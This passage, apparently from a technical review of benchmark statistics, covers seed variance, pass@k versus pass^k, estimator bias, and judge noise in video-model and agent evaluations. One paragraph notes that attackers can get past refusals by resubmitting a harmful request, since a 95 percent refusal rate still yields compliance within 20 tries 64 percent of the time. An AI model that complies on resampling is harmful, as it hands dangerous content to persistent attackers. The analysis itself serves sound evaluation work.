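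Independent coin flips would have given a different pattern. If each clip had a 66 percent chance of being right, regardless of the other clip in its pair, about six pairs would have had two wrong clips (50 × 0.34² = 5.8). The chance of seeing no such pair would be about 1 in 500. The same calculation for the other three models that take a prompt and a first frame points the same way:

| Model | Correct clips | Both right | One right | Neither right |
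|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 66 | 16 (22 expected) | 34 (22) | 0 (6) |
| Wan 2.2 | 65 | 16 (21) | 33 (23) | 1 (6) |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 57 | 10 (16) | 37 (25) | 3 (9) |
| LongCat-Video | 47 | 4 (11) | 39 (25) | 7 (14) |

The numbers in brackets are what independent coin flips would give. All four models have more pairs with exactly one correct clip than that, and fewer with two or none.

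The simplest explanation is that MiniMax-H3 has a default ending. A model that always produced the more familiar outcome, whatever the hidden value, would get exactly one clip right in every pair, scoring 50 percent on clips and 0 percent on pairs. MiniMax-H3's results are consistent with using the hidden value in 16 pairs and producing the default ending in the other 34, since (2 × 16 + 34)/100 is 66 percent. The 66 percent score overstates how well the model uses the hidden value, because a model can get half of the clips right without using it.

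Another explanation is possible if the two clips of a pair had the same seed, but the paper doesn't state whether they did. The same starting noise might have pushed both clips towards one ending, and another seed might have pushed both towards the opposite one. The compliance probability p could then be near 0.5 for both cases, as with model A. With a default ending, p is close to 1 for one case and close to 0 for the other, as with model B. A few more clips per case, with new seeds, would distinguish the two explanations.

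With only 50 pairs, the pair score is also imprecise. The *Wilson interval* contains every value of p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.32 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/50).

The confidence interval for 16 correct pairs out of 50 runs from about 21 to 46 percent, and the exact interval extends about a percentage point further at each end. HunyuanVideo 1.5 got 10 pairs right, which gives an interval from 11 to 33 percent, so the two models' intervals overlap considerably.

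The two clips in a pair are not independent, so applying the formula for Var(S) to the 100 clips as if they were separate prompts would be wrong. It would give MiniMax-H3's clip score a standard error of 4.7 points. Treating each pair as one unit gives 3.3 points, because when one clip fails, the other nearly always succeeds. In other benchmarks, variants of the same scene can tend to succeed or fail together, and treating them as separate prompts then underestimates the error.

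Scores fall sharply under a stricter reading of the rule, in which the wrong ending must not appear at any point in the clip. Zhang and colleagues found that it appeared in 72 of MiniMax-H3's clips, including 40 that finished correctly. Only 26 clips met the stricter standard, and no two of them came from the same pair.

Single samples were still enough to detect large improvements, though not to measure their sizes precisely. When the prompt also described the required final state, MiniMax-H3 got 32 of the 50 pairs right, a gain of 32 percentage points (95 percent interval 16 to 48). Zhang and colleagues then added software that applies the rule itself and gives the video model a detailed description of the result. With this addition, the model got 46 pairs right, a further gain of 28 points (95 percent interval 12 to 44).

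### How much whole-benchmark averages move

A few studies have repeated an entire benchmark to see how much the average changes. In *EmoTrace-Bench*, the test of emotional expression in video, Wang and colleagues generated all 448 videos three times with Kling-3.0. Across the three batches, the share that expressed the requested emotion ranged from 72.5 to 76.1 percent, and the share that also had the requested intensity ranged from 45.5 to 49.3 percent. None of the differences between batches was statistically significant.

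These changes are small compared with the differences between models. Across the twelve models in the benchmark, the emotion score ranged from 49.3 to 87.0 percent, and the score for emotion plus intensity ranged from 29.9 to 55.1 percent. A single batch is therefore enough to tell the best models from the worst.

One sample per prompt isn't enough to rank models whose scores are close. Kling-3.0 scored 44.2 percent for emotion plus intensity in the main results, which were also based on one video per prompt. That is lower than its score in any of the three repeat batches, and it puts the model eighth of twelve. With its highest repeat score, 49.3 percent, it would be fifth if the other models' scores stayed the same.

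A stable average also doesn't mean that individual prompts give stable results. Suppose Kling-3.0 had the same 74 percent chance of showing the right emotion on every prompt, so that chance alone determined each result. With 448 prompts, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of three batch scores would average about 3.5 points. The actual gap was 3.6 points, close to what chance alone would produce. The same is true for emotion plus intensity, where the calculation gives 4.0 points and the actual gap was 3.8.

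Three batches are too few to show this, and the expanded prompts also changed between batches. But the result shows that an average can stay within four points even if a large share of the videos change from success to failure or back. The average is steady mainly because it covers 448 prompts.

The steadiest results come from robotics. In *EVEWorld*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran FlowWAM, a model that takes a picture and an instruction and generates a video of a robot carrying out the task. They ran it five times on a set of 1,000 prompts, with a different seed each time. The overall scores were 57.12, 56.89, 57.57, 57.37 and 57.46, a range of 0.68 points.

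This score averages eleven measures, including image quality and smoothness of motion, so it is not a compliance rate. Most of the measures change little from one seed to another. On a smaller set of 50 prompts, the overall score ranged from 53.5 to 55.6 over five seeds, while the score for following instructions, the closest of the eleven to rule compliance, ranged from 47.2 to 54.8. The larger variation comes partly from having fewer prompts and partly from the measure itself.

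Other results in *EVEWorld* are less stable. The researchers compared ordinary training with their own method, which teaches a model to keep track of the object the robot is handling. On 126 robot tasks, their method improved instruction following by 7.3 points with one seed and by only 1.3 points with another. They see this as a consistent advantage, and their method did do better with both seeds. But anyone who had seen only the first result would have expected an improvement more than five times as large as the one from the second seed.

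On PBench, another robotics benchmark, the ordinarily trained model scored 57.4, 53.4 and 59.6 with three different seeds on 3.8-second clips. The improved model scored 59.3, 55.1 and 60.6 with the same seeds. Each model's score varied by up to 6.2 points across seeds, but the improvement at each seed was between 1.0 and 1.9 points. This is why comparisons between models often use the same prompts and seeds for both (see the section on ranking).

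### When a large improvement rests on a few clips

The main claim of *EVEWorld* concerns the physical rule that the object a robot is handling should not multiply or disappear. A program counts the objects at regular moments in each clip and records a violation if the count is wrong twice in a row, unless the robot's arm is hiding the missing object. The share of clips with a violation fell from 11.1 percent with ordinary training to 1.6 percent with the new method, which the paper describes as an 85.7 percent reduction.

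Only 63 of the 126 tasks were suitable for this test, with one clip per task, so the reduction is from seven violating clips to one. The paper's 95 percent intervals are 5.5 to 21.2 percent for the ordinary model and 0.3 to 8.5 percent for the new one, so they overlap. Another version of the new model, listed with a different seed, had two violations, which would make the reduction 71 percent. When a rule is rarely broken, a percentage change can look precise even though it depends on a handful of clips.

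A larger test supports the claim better. On 157 clips from the WorldArena benchmark, the model with ordinary training broke the rule in 43 and the new model in 21. The intervals for the two violation rates, 21.0 to 34.8 percent and 8.9 to 19.6 percent, don't overlap. The improvement appears to be real, but violations fell by about half on this set, not by six-sevenths.

In the same test, the model from which both versions started got the same score as the version with ordinary training but failed on different videos. Each broke the rule in 43 of the 157 clips. The training may have fixed some failures and caused others, or a second run of the starting model might also have failed on different videos. One clip per task is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

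### When errors do not average out

Adding prompts shrinks the standard error only if luck on one prompt is unrelated to luck on the others. Using the same seed for every prompt can break this condition. In the hump scenes described earlier, Wan 2.2's ball crossed every hump with seed 0 and none with seed 1. A benchmark of only the humps that the ball should not be able to cross would have scored 0 percent with seed 0 and 100 percent with seed 1, and adding more such humps would probably not have narrowed the gap.

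This is an extreme case, because the scenes were almost identical. In a varied benchmark, the same starting noise probably helps on some prompts and hurts on others. But we can't tell from results with a single fixed seed, as in *PVBench*, how much the scores depend on that seed. Using a different seed for each prompt takes no extra compute and removes the risk of relying on one seed.

A score also becomes biased if somebody chooses which run to report. Suppose a developer runs model A on all 100 prompts five times and publishes the best score. That score would average about 56 percent, although the true mean is 50. Model B would gain nothing, because it gets the same score on those prompts every time. Choosing the best run therefore favours inconsistent models. Zhang and colleagues state in *WorldState-Bench* that their own system did not use the compliance results to choose among several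 clips, which rules out a related problem.

### How many runs current benchmarks use

Benchmarks differ widely in how many prompts they use and how many times they run each one. The table counts one model's outputs under the standard procedure and leaves out extra stability checks.

| Benchmark or study | Prompts or tasks | Runs per prompt | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EmoTrace-Bench* | 448 | 1 | 448 |
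| *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* | 321 | 1 | 321 |
| *WorldState-Bench* | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| *Every Model Cheats* | 69 | 1 | 69 |
| *DMAIC-Bench* | 97 | 3 | 291 |
| *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| MME-CoF | 59 | 6 | 354 |
| Veo 3 tasks of Wiedemer and colleagues | 62 | 12 | 744 |
| *CaliBench* | 9 | 32 | 288 |
| *PAWBench* | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

*Every Model Cheats* combines each of its 23 tasks with three sets of instructions, for a total of 69 prompts. The audio-video benchmark has 321 prompts, 53 of which deliberately ask for something physically impossible.

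*CaliBench* and the audio-video benchmark generate a similar number of clips per model but spread them differently across scenes. The audio-video benchmark's 321 clips, one per prompt, give a fairly precise average over a wide range of scenes but don't show which failures would happen again. *CaliBench* uses its 288 clips to show in detail how a model behaves when the same scene is repeated, but they cover only nine scenes, so their average is weak evidence about other scenes.

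## How does repeated sampling change the score?

Running each prompt more often makes a model's average compliance rate more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it. But scores rise with the number of runs if a benchmark requires only one good output per prompt, and fall if it requires every output to be good. For example, the model Kimi-K3 attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. It succeeded at least once on 94 percent of the tasks and every time on 13 percent.

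### Three summaries of the same runs

For one prompt with compliance probability p and independent runs, the three usual summaries are

average = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. A benchmark averages each over its prompts.

Researchers first used pass@k to evaluate models that write code. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark of programming problems, it originated with Kulal and colleagues (2019), who counted a problem as solved if at least one of k generated programs passed every test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the estimation method that most later work uses. The other measure, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test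 of agents that talk to customers and must follow a company's policy.

Models A, B and C from the previous section all comply half the time on average, but the other two summaries separate them at k = 4:

| Model | Average | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: p is 0.5 on every prompt | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| B: p is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C: p is 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the rest | 50% | 67% | 33% |

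Models A and B are the two extremes. For any model with average p̄, pass^k lies between p̄^k and p̄, and pass@k lies between p̄ and 1 − (1 − p̄)^k. If every prompt has the same chance of passing, pass^k equals p̄^k and pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p̄)^k. If every prompt is certain to pass or certain to fail, both measures equal p̄. At k = 2, each measure differs from p̄ by exactly the sampling variance.

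A single-sample score of 50 percent is therefore compatible with a pass^4 anywhere from 6 to 50 percent, and only repeated runs can narrow the range. Estimating pass^k by raising the average score to the power k assumes that every model is like A. For Kimi-K3, which averaged 57.4 percent on the business tasks, this method would predict a pass^20 of about 0.0015 percent.

### Estimating the measures from n runs

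The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k runs and see whether any of them succeeded. This gives only a yes or a no for each prompt, so the result varies a lot from one test to the next. A better method makes n runs, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs would have passed:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

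As before, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The ball turned back, obeying the rule, in seven of the ten clips of the ball and the hump. The ten clips form C(10, 2) = 45 pairs. Both clips obey the rule in 21 pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 21/45, or 0.47. Both break it in 3, so at least one obeys it in the other 42, and the estimate of pass@2 is 42/45, or 0.93.

Both estimates are unbiased. The probability that both runs in any given pair succeed is p², so the share of pairs in which both succeed is also p² on average. The same argument applies to pairs of failures and to larger groups of runs.

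A common alternative is to put the observed rate c/n into the formulas in place of p. This *plug-in estimate* gives 0.49 and 0.91 for the ball, but it is biased. The observed rate varies around p, and when it is raised to a power, an overestimate increases the result more than an equal underestimate decreases it. If p is 0.7, the average of (c/n)² over many sets of ten runs is 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.3/10, or 0.511. For pass@k the error goes the other way, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues warn that the plug-in estimate is consistently too low.

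The bias depends on n, which varies between and within studies. *PythonSaga* notes that the developers of StarCoder, a code-writing model, used 200 samples per problem for open models and 20 for models they could access only through a provider's interface. With the unbiased formula, this difference doesn't raise or lower either group's scores on average.

### Twenty runs on 507 business tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on support-desk tasks. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, covers an online shop, a hotel booking service, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical retail task, a customer wants a refund for part of an order. The agent has to find the right order, check it against company policy, ask for anything the customer left out, and change only the relevant record.

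Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer and should reveal further facts only when the agent asks for them. After the conversation, software compares the company's database with the one correct final state. A wrong, missing or extra change fails the run. In 30 of the 507 tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a stated requirement. The system restores the database before every run, so one attempt cannot affect the next.

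Each model attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The table gives the results for eight of the models. The fourth column is the unbiased estimate of pass^20, calculated from the published number of tasks with 20 successes, and the last column is the paper's reported pass^20.

| Model | Average | pass@20 | pass^20, unbiased | pass^20, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
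| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 8.7% | 11.8% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, so a benchmark with one run per task could hardly have distinguished them, but their repeated runs are very different. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 231 tasks, failed every time on 147 and had mixed results on only 129, which makes it much closer to model B. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks, or 80 percent, and is much closer to model A.

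Which model looks better therefore depends on the summary used. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth of the 18 models on the average and second on pass^20, but only eleventh on pass@20. Qwen3.6-27B, a much weaker model with an average of 32.9 percent, has a higher pass@20 than GPT-6 Astra (78.5 percent). Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20.

A model that usually succeeds can still have a low pass^20. If its probability of success on a task is 0.95, it will succeed 20 times in a row only 36 percent of the time. Li, Ko and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed request to the provider, as failed runs, so faults outside the model also lower the score. If one run in a hundred failed this way, a model that otherwise made no mistakes would have a pass^20 of 82 percent.

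Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, which words its replies differently each time. In an audit of 19,390 of these replies, automatic judges flagged 6.3 percent for a contradiction or for a consequential claim that neither the task nor the conversation supported. Two human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies, so the true rate is probably lower. Repeated runs therefore measure how reliably an agent deals with a somewhat variable customer. This is closer to real use than a fixed script, but it does not isolate the agent's own inconsistency.

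### When near misses count towards pass^20

The last two columns of the table differ because the paper uses the plug-in estimate for pass^20. With k and n both equal to 20, the unbiased estimate is the fraction of tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7 percent. The paper reports 11.75 percent, equivalent to almost 60 tasks.

The other 16 or so come from near misses. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs adds 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, to the plug-in total, and one with 18 successes adds 0.12. Although a task with 19 successes could well have a high p, crediting near misses tends to make the total too high, because the plug-in method already gives full credit to tasks that got 20 successes by luck. If p is 0.9 on a task, the true pass^20 is 0.12, but the plug-in estimate from 20 runs averages 0.26.

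Li, Ko and colleagues deliberately chose a biased estimate because the unbiased one is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it cannot distinguish between weak models on hard tasks. As a result, Grok-4.3 receives a pass^20 of 0.72 percent even though it did not succeed in all 20 runs on any task. A smaller k would solve the same problem without the bias. With 20 runs and k = 5, the unbiased formula gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.75, and even a task with five successes scores above zero.

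The two estimates can also rank models differently. Kimi-K3 leads the older Claude Opus 4.6 in the published figures, 17.6 to 15.5 percent, but has a perfect record on 68 tasks, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 4.6. The published figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53 percent, matches its share of perfect tasks (241 of 507), so it appears to come from the unbiased formula, unlike the figures around it. GPT-6 Astra is second either way, but the gap between it and Claude Opus 5 is 0.6 points in the published figures and 2.0 points when both are scored with the same formula.

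### Several attempts in video benchmarks

Most video benchmarks that run each prompt more than once have reported pass@k. The four discussed here date from late 2025, and newer versions have since overtaken the models they tested.

Chen, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *TiViBench*, tested visual reasoning with 595 pairs of a picture and a prompt, including mazes, Sudoku and the use of tools. They reported pass@1 for seven models and pass@5 for the four open ones. The last column below is the pass@5 that each model would have if all prompts were equally difficult for it:

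| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 if every prompt had the same p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX1.5 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 9.7% |
| HunyuanVideo | 4.0% | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Wan 2.1 | 8.4% | 15.3% | 35.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 9.4% | 16.5% | 39.0% |

Five attempts roughly doubled the scores, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of latent reasoning ability in the open models. Wan 2.2's failure on all five attempts for 83.5 percent of the prompts is at least as informative. Its pass@5 of 16.5 percent is far below the 39 percent expected if every prompt had the same chance of success. Its successes are therefore concentrated on a small share of the prompts, and most of its failures are likely to recur.

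Pass@k also rises with more samples when a model is only guessing. On a puzzle with three possible answers, a model that picks one at random has a pass@5 of 87 percent. Only a comparison with random answers can show how much of an increase reflects ability.

The study also tested VideoTPO, a method for improving the prompts. The video model makes two clips, and GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, compares them and rewrites the prompt to address their faults. With the new prompts, Wan 2.1 scored 18.2 percent, more than its pass@5 with the old ones. Unlike repeated sampling, rewriting the prompt can change p. But GPT-4o may have contributed part of the solution, as the prompt rewriter for Veo 3 may have done with Sudoku.

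*VIPER* sets a stricter standard for a successful clip. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *VIPER*, required that the clip reach its goal and that every frame in a sample of one per second obey the rules of the task, such as not crossing the walls of a maze. GPT-5 judged the clips. On the benchmark's 309 items, pass@8 was more than twice as high as pass@1 for both of the models that they ran repeatedly:

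| Model and domain | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, all six domains | 20.3% | 34.3% | 43.2% |
| Sora 2, all six domains | 23.3% | 46.1% | 58.6% |
| Veo 3.1, physics | 14.7% | 25.8% | 35.7% |
| Sora 2, physics | 9.4% | 38.5% | 49.3% |

On physics, Veo 3.1 leads with one attempt and Sora 2 leads with four or eight. Veo 3.1 may be reliable on a few physics prompts while Sora 2 succeeds occasionally on many. But a model that averages 9.4 percent on one attempt, as Sora 2 does, can have a pass@4 of at most 32.6 percent, and Sora 2's observed pass@4 is 38.5 percent. Chance must have lowered its pass@1, raised its pass@4, or both. The pass@1 scores match the benchmark's main results, which use one clip per prompt, so Veo 3.1's lead with one attempt may be partly luck.

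*V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@5 as its main score. Six models each generated five clips for 326 problems of four kinds. Averaged over the four kinds, pass@5 ranged from 10.7 percent for Seedance 1.0 Lite to 43.9 percent for Sora 2. On one kind, which covers arithmetic, computer code, Sudoku and tic-tac-toe, Sora 2 had a pass@5 of 72 percent. The share of its clips that were correct could have been anywhere from 14.4 percent, if it solved each of its successful problems only once in five attempts, to 72 percent, if it solved them every time. The same 9,780 clips would also have been enough to calculate the average and pass^5.

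Scoring in *V-ReasonBench* is also lenient because it checks only a clip's last frame, not how the clip got there. Luo and colleagues describe a clip in which a mouse reaches the cheese after passing through solid walls. They tried to choose problems in which a faulty process would lead to a wrong last frame, but clips with a faulty process and a correct ending can be common in other benchmarks. On 50 problems from such benchmarks, Li, Gu and colleagues found that 66 percent of Veo 3.1's clips had a correct last frame and only 30 percent were correct throughout. A pass@5 based on last frames requires only one acceptable ending in five attempts, a much weaker standard than compliance with a rule.

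The physics part of *V-ReasonBench* has only 30 problems. The best models solved 11 of them at least once and the worst solved 7, so the ranking there depends on very few clips.

In *Reasoning via Video*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Wan 2.2 on solved examples and tested it on their maze benchmark, VR-Bench, with up to 16 attempts per problem. On mazes with curved paths, taking the best of 16 attempts instead of a single one improved the results by roughly 10 to 20 percent, depending on the difficulty and the measure. They describe this as making the model's reasoning more reliable, which is misleading because taking the best of more attempts can never lower the score and doesn't change the chance that any one clip is right. Training did change that chance, as the model never drew the exact shortest path through these mazes before training and did so 56.9 percent of the time afterwards.

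### Finding the good output

A pass@k of 94 percent is useful only to a user who can tell which of the k outputs is a good one. A user who picks one at random succeeds at the average rate for a single output, regardless of k.

For computer code with thorough tests, recognition is easy. The business tasks show how hard it can be elsewhere. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many looked successful from the outside. In 67 percent of them, the agent had ended the conversation normally and changed at least one record, and its last tool call had returned no error. Suppose that a manager uses these signs to choose among repeated runs of a task with p = 0.5, and that every successful run shows them. An accepted run is then correct with probability

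0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67) = 0.60.

The manager gets from 50 to 60 percent, and no number of additional runs will improve on that, even though pass@k approaches 100 percent.

A human viewer can often see when a ball in a video moves impossibly, but watching every candidate takes time, and automatic selection is less dependable. In *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several programs for choosing the most physically plausible of eight clips. They used the small open model Wan2.2-TI2V-5B and the revised Physics-IQ scoring, in which a second real recording of the same experiment would score 100. The columns show three ways of generating the eight clips: the ordinary procedure, a method called P&P that steers towards motion that is likely under the model, and the researchers' own HA-Sampler, which adds guidance from a separate model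 of physical plausibility.

| How the clip was chosen | Ordinary | P&P | HA-Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 26.38 | 27.02 | 27.18 |
| GeoPhys | 25.67 | 26.97 | 26.98 |
| Gemma-4 | 26.55 | 26.24 | 27.65 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.18 | 28.74 | 28.49 |
| WMReward | 30.51 | 30.64 | 31.68 |
| HA-Scorer | 30.88 | 31.40 | 32.25 |

GeoPhys, which measures how smoothly the content of a clip changes over time, did slightly worse than random choice in all three columns. Gemma-4, a language model that can read images, did worse in one column and slightly better in the other two. All these differences are below one point. In the study of Physics-IQ by Rädsch and colleagues, Sora 2's score varied by about that much between runs. Neither program therefore had a detectable effect, although generating eight clips to choose from costs eight times as much as generating one.

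The best two programs, WMReward and HA-Scorer, did raise the score, by about four to five points. WMReward measures how far a clip departs from the predictions of a separate model of the world. HA-Scorer, which Zheng and colleagues developed, calculates how probable the clip is according to the video model that made it. Even so, the highest score in the table is only 32 out of 100. Good programs can also still make obvious mistakes. In one test, a mechanical grabber drops a ball onto a pile of sand, and both Qwen3-VL and WMReward chose clips in which the ball flies upwards.

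Selection cannot help when all eight clips break the rule in the same way. It may also do harm when several outcomes are correct, because choosing the most probable clips may suppress rare but physically valid ones, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If a video model already shows one face of a die too often, that face would appear even more often among the selected clips.

### Which summary suits which use

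Pass@k is the right measure for a search with a reliable check. A programmer with a complete set of tests, or a mathematician whose software verifies proofs, can discard any number of failures and keep the one success. A video editor who needs a single clip of a glass ball is in a similar position, as long as any errors are visible and the editor can afford eight clips.

The failures also have to be harmless. Thinkingbox restores its database before each run, but a real company cannot undo a refund to the wrong customer by asking the agent to try again. In 43 percent of the failed runs that Li, Ko and colleagues examined, the agent had left behind an extra, unwanted change. For such tasks, pass@20 describes a situation that occurs only in the test.

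When a rule must hold every time the same request comes up, the appropriate measure is pass^k. A help desk may receive the same password question hundreds of times, and each customer sees only their own answer. The value of k should reflect how many repetitions must occur without a violation, rather than how many runs the budget allowed.

However, pass^k applies only to repetitions of one prompt. If 20 customers each bring a different task, drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that all 20 succeed is p̄²⁰, whatever the spread of p. For example, one model might have p = 0.99 on every task, while another always succeeds on 99 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have an 82 percent chance of completing 20 different tasks without an error. They differ only when the same task comes up 20 times, with a pass^20 of 82 percent for the first and 99 percent for the second. For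 varied traffic, a single-sample score is therefore enough, because the expected number of violations depends only on the average.

With harmful requests, the developer wants the model to refuse every time, while an attacker who can resubmit the request needs only one full answer. The attacker's pass@k is therefore exactly 1 minus the developer's pass^k. A model that refuses a request 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of complying at least once in 20 attempts. Unlike the manager with the business tasks, the attacker may recognise a success at a glance.

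Small judging errors, discussed in the next section, can change pass@k and pass^k substantially, and the uncertainty of both measures depends on the number of runs as well as the number of prompts. Benchmark developers do not have to choose between the two in advance if they publish the number of successes and runs for each prompt. Readers can then calculate the average, pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of runs, and check which estimator produced the reported scores.

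## How much of the variation comes from the judge?

Judges can add nearly as much variation as the models they score. In one video benchmark, scores typically moved by about 10 points when the same judge rescored the same clip, and by 11 to 18 points when the model generated a new clip. Judges also make consistent errors, which repetition doesn't remove.

Measuring the judge's share takes two experiments. In one, the judge scores the same output again, so any change in the score comes from the judge. In the other, the model generates a new output from the same prompt, and the judge scores that. The second experiment mixes both sources of variation. If they are independent, their variances add:

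variance between new outputs = variance from generation + variance from judging.

Most of the repeated-run studies described so far ran only the second experiment, so some of the inconsistency they found may come from the judge.

### Judging the same video again

*EGO2ACT* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) reports both experiments. The benchmark has 110 everyday tasks for a hand to carry out in a first-person video, such as packing a toothbrush and toothpaste into a travel case. Six video models made three clips per task. The judge, built on the language model Gemini-3.7-Flash, lists the steps a task needs and answers yes-or-no questions about each step from frames of the clip. For physics, it makes four checks in a fixed order, starting with whether objects keep their identity and number, and stops at the first failure. A step scores 0 if the first check fails and 100 if all four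 pass, so one changed answer can change the score a lot.

The judge scored 354 videos twice. The difference d between a video's two scores contains two random errors, so the standard deviation of a single score is the square root of half the average d².

| Points out of 100 | Task completion | Physics | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, same video judged again | 8.1 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
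| Standard deviation, new video from another seed | – | – | 11.4 to 18.4 |
| Average excess over human scores | 8.1 | 24.1 | 15.4 |

The final score is the geometric mean of the other two. On generated videos alone, its judging error was 11.6 points. If the spread between seeds is 18.4 points, the top of its range, the judge would account for about 40 percent of the variance (11.6²/18.4²), leaving a standard deviation of about 14 points for generation. At the bottom of the range, judging error could explain nearly all the variation. These shares are rough because Irawan and colleagues averaged the two figures in different ways. They advise against using the judge for verdicts on single clips. A model's average covers about 330 clips, which reduces the random judging error to less than a point.

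In *SemComp-Bench*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated only the judging. Seven models each made one video for each of 60 prompts, such as folding a banknote into a turtle, and the language model Doubao-Seed-1.8 judged every video three times. Across the three judging runs, the standard deviation was 1.0 to 4.4 points for the share of videos judged to achieve the outcome and 1.0 to 8.8 points for the share judged physically plausible.

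Independent errors on individual videos can't explain how much some of the other criteria varied. CogVideoX's pass rate for visual clarity averaged 81.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. If each verdict were independent, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.811 × 0.189/60), or 5.1 points, and a set of three runs would show 13.5 points or more only about once in 1,200 times. Phantom-1.3B's pass rate for stability within a scene had a standard deviation of 15.8 points, when independent verdicts would give at most 6.5. The judge was probably stricter on many videos at once in some runs. Tu and colleagues called the judge at different times, so the hosted model may have changed between calls. Adding videos would not average out a shift that affects all of them.

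*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty in a judge. Gemini 3 Flash scored 300 clips from 1 to 5 on up to 16 qualities, using ten questions per quality. Within one judging run, the ten answers for a quality often differed widely. On physical mechanics, their variance exceeded 1.5 for 53 percent of the clips. Most of this spread is useful information, because the questions cover different details and a clip can get some of them right and others wrong. A variance above 4, which Inbasekar and colleagues treat as a sign of self-contradiction, occurred in only 0.9 percent of all cases.

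Repeating the whole evaluation barely changed the overall average, which went from 4.104 to 4.109. But the score for a given clip and quality changed by 0.44 points on average, and the models in third and fourth place swapped.

Replacing the judge had a larger effect. On 120 of the clips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every model about 0.8 to 1.0 points lower on average than Gemini did, although pairwise comparisons put the six models in the same order. A benchmark that counted a score of 4 as compliance would probably report very different compliance rates with the two judges.

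A judge can also be repeatable without being more accurate. Inbasekar and colleagues ran the open model Gemma 4 with greedy decoding, which made its scores deterministic, but Gemma's ranking of the models matched the human ranking less closely than Gemini's did. Human judgements vary too. One person who compared 750 pairs of clips twice made the same choice 89.7 percent of the time, while different people agreed on 66.9 percent of choices.

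### Twenty-three runs of one benchmark

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited four tests of tool-using agents. They ran one, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same setup. The overall score on its 95 tasks ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with an average of 69.4 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

Both the agent's work and the judge's grading could change between these runs. For every task, the judge (GPT-4.1-mini) writes a new list of criteria and then grades the agent's work against it, so it can hold the same work to stricter criteria in one run than in another. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the judge's effect would require scoring the same recorded attempts repeatedly.

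The spread is close to what chance could produce. If task results are independent and average 69.4 percent, the standard deviation of the score can be at most

√(0.694 × 0.306/95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points.

It reaches this maximum only if every task has the same chance of passing, like model A in the earlier examples. The observed 5.4 points is higher, which could mean that something shifted many results in the same run, such as a tool server failing. But 23 runs are too few to show that the true standard deviation is above the maximum, since its 95 percent interval is about 4.2 to 7.6 points. The gap of 18.9 points between the best and worst runs is also close to the 18 points expected from 23 runs with a standard deviation of 4.7.

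Even the lower limit of 4.2 points corresponds to 78 percent of the maximum variance, so either most tasks had quite uncertain results or results within a run were positively correlated. The scores alone can't show whether the agent or the judge was responsible.

Experts also checked the official verdicts on 496 tasks from the four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of them, or 18.5 percent. On LiveMCPBench they disagreed with 29 of 95. Repeating a benchmark might not reveal such errors, since a verdict can be wrong in the same way every time.

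### Working back from the observed rate

A pass-or-fail judge can make two errors. Let a be the share of compliant outputs that it wrongly fails, and b the share of violating outputs that it wrongly passes. If the true compliance rate is p, then

observed rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

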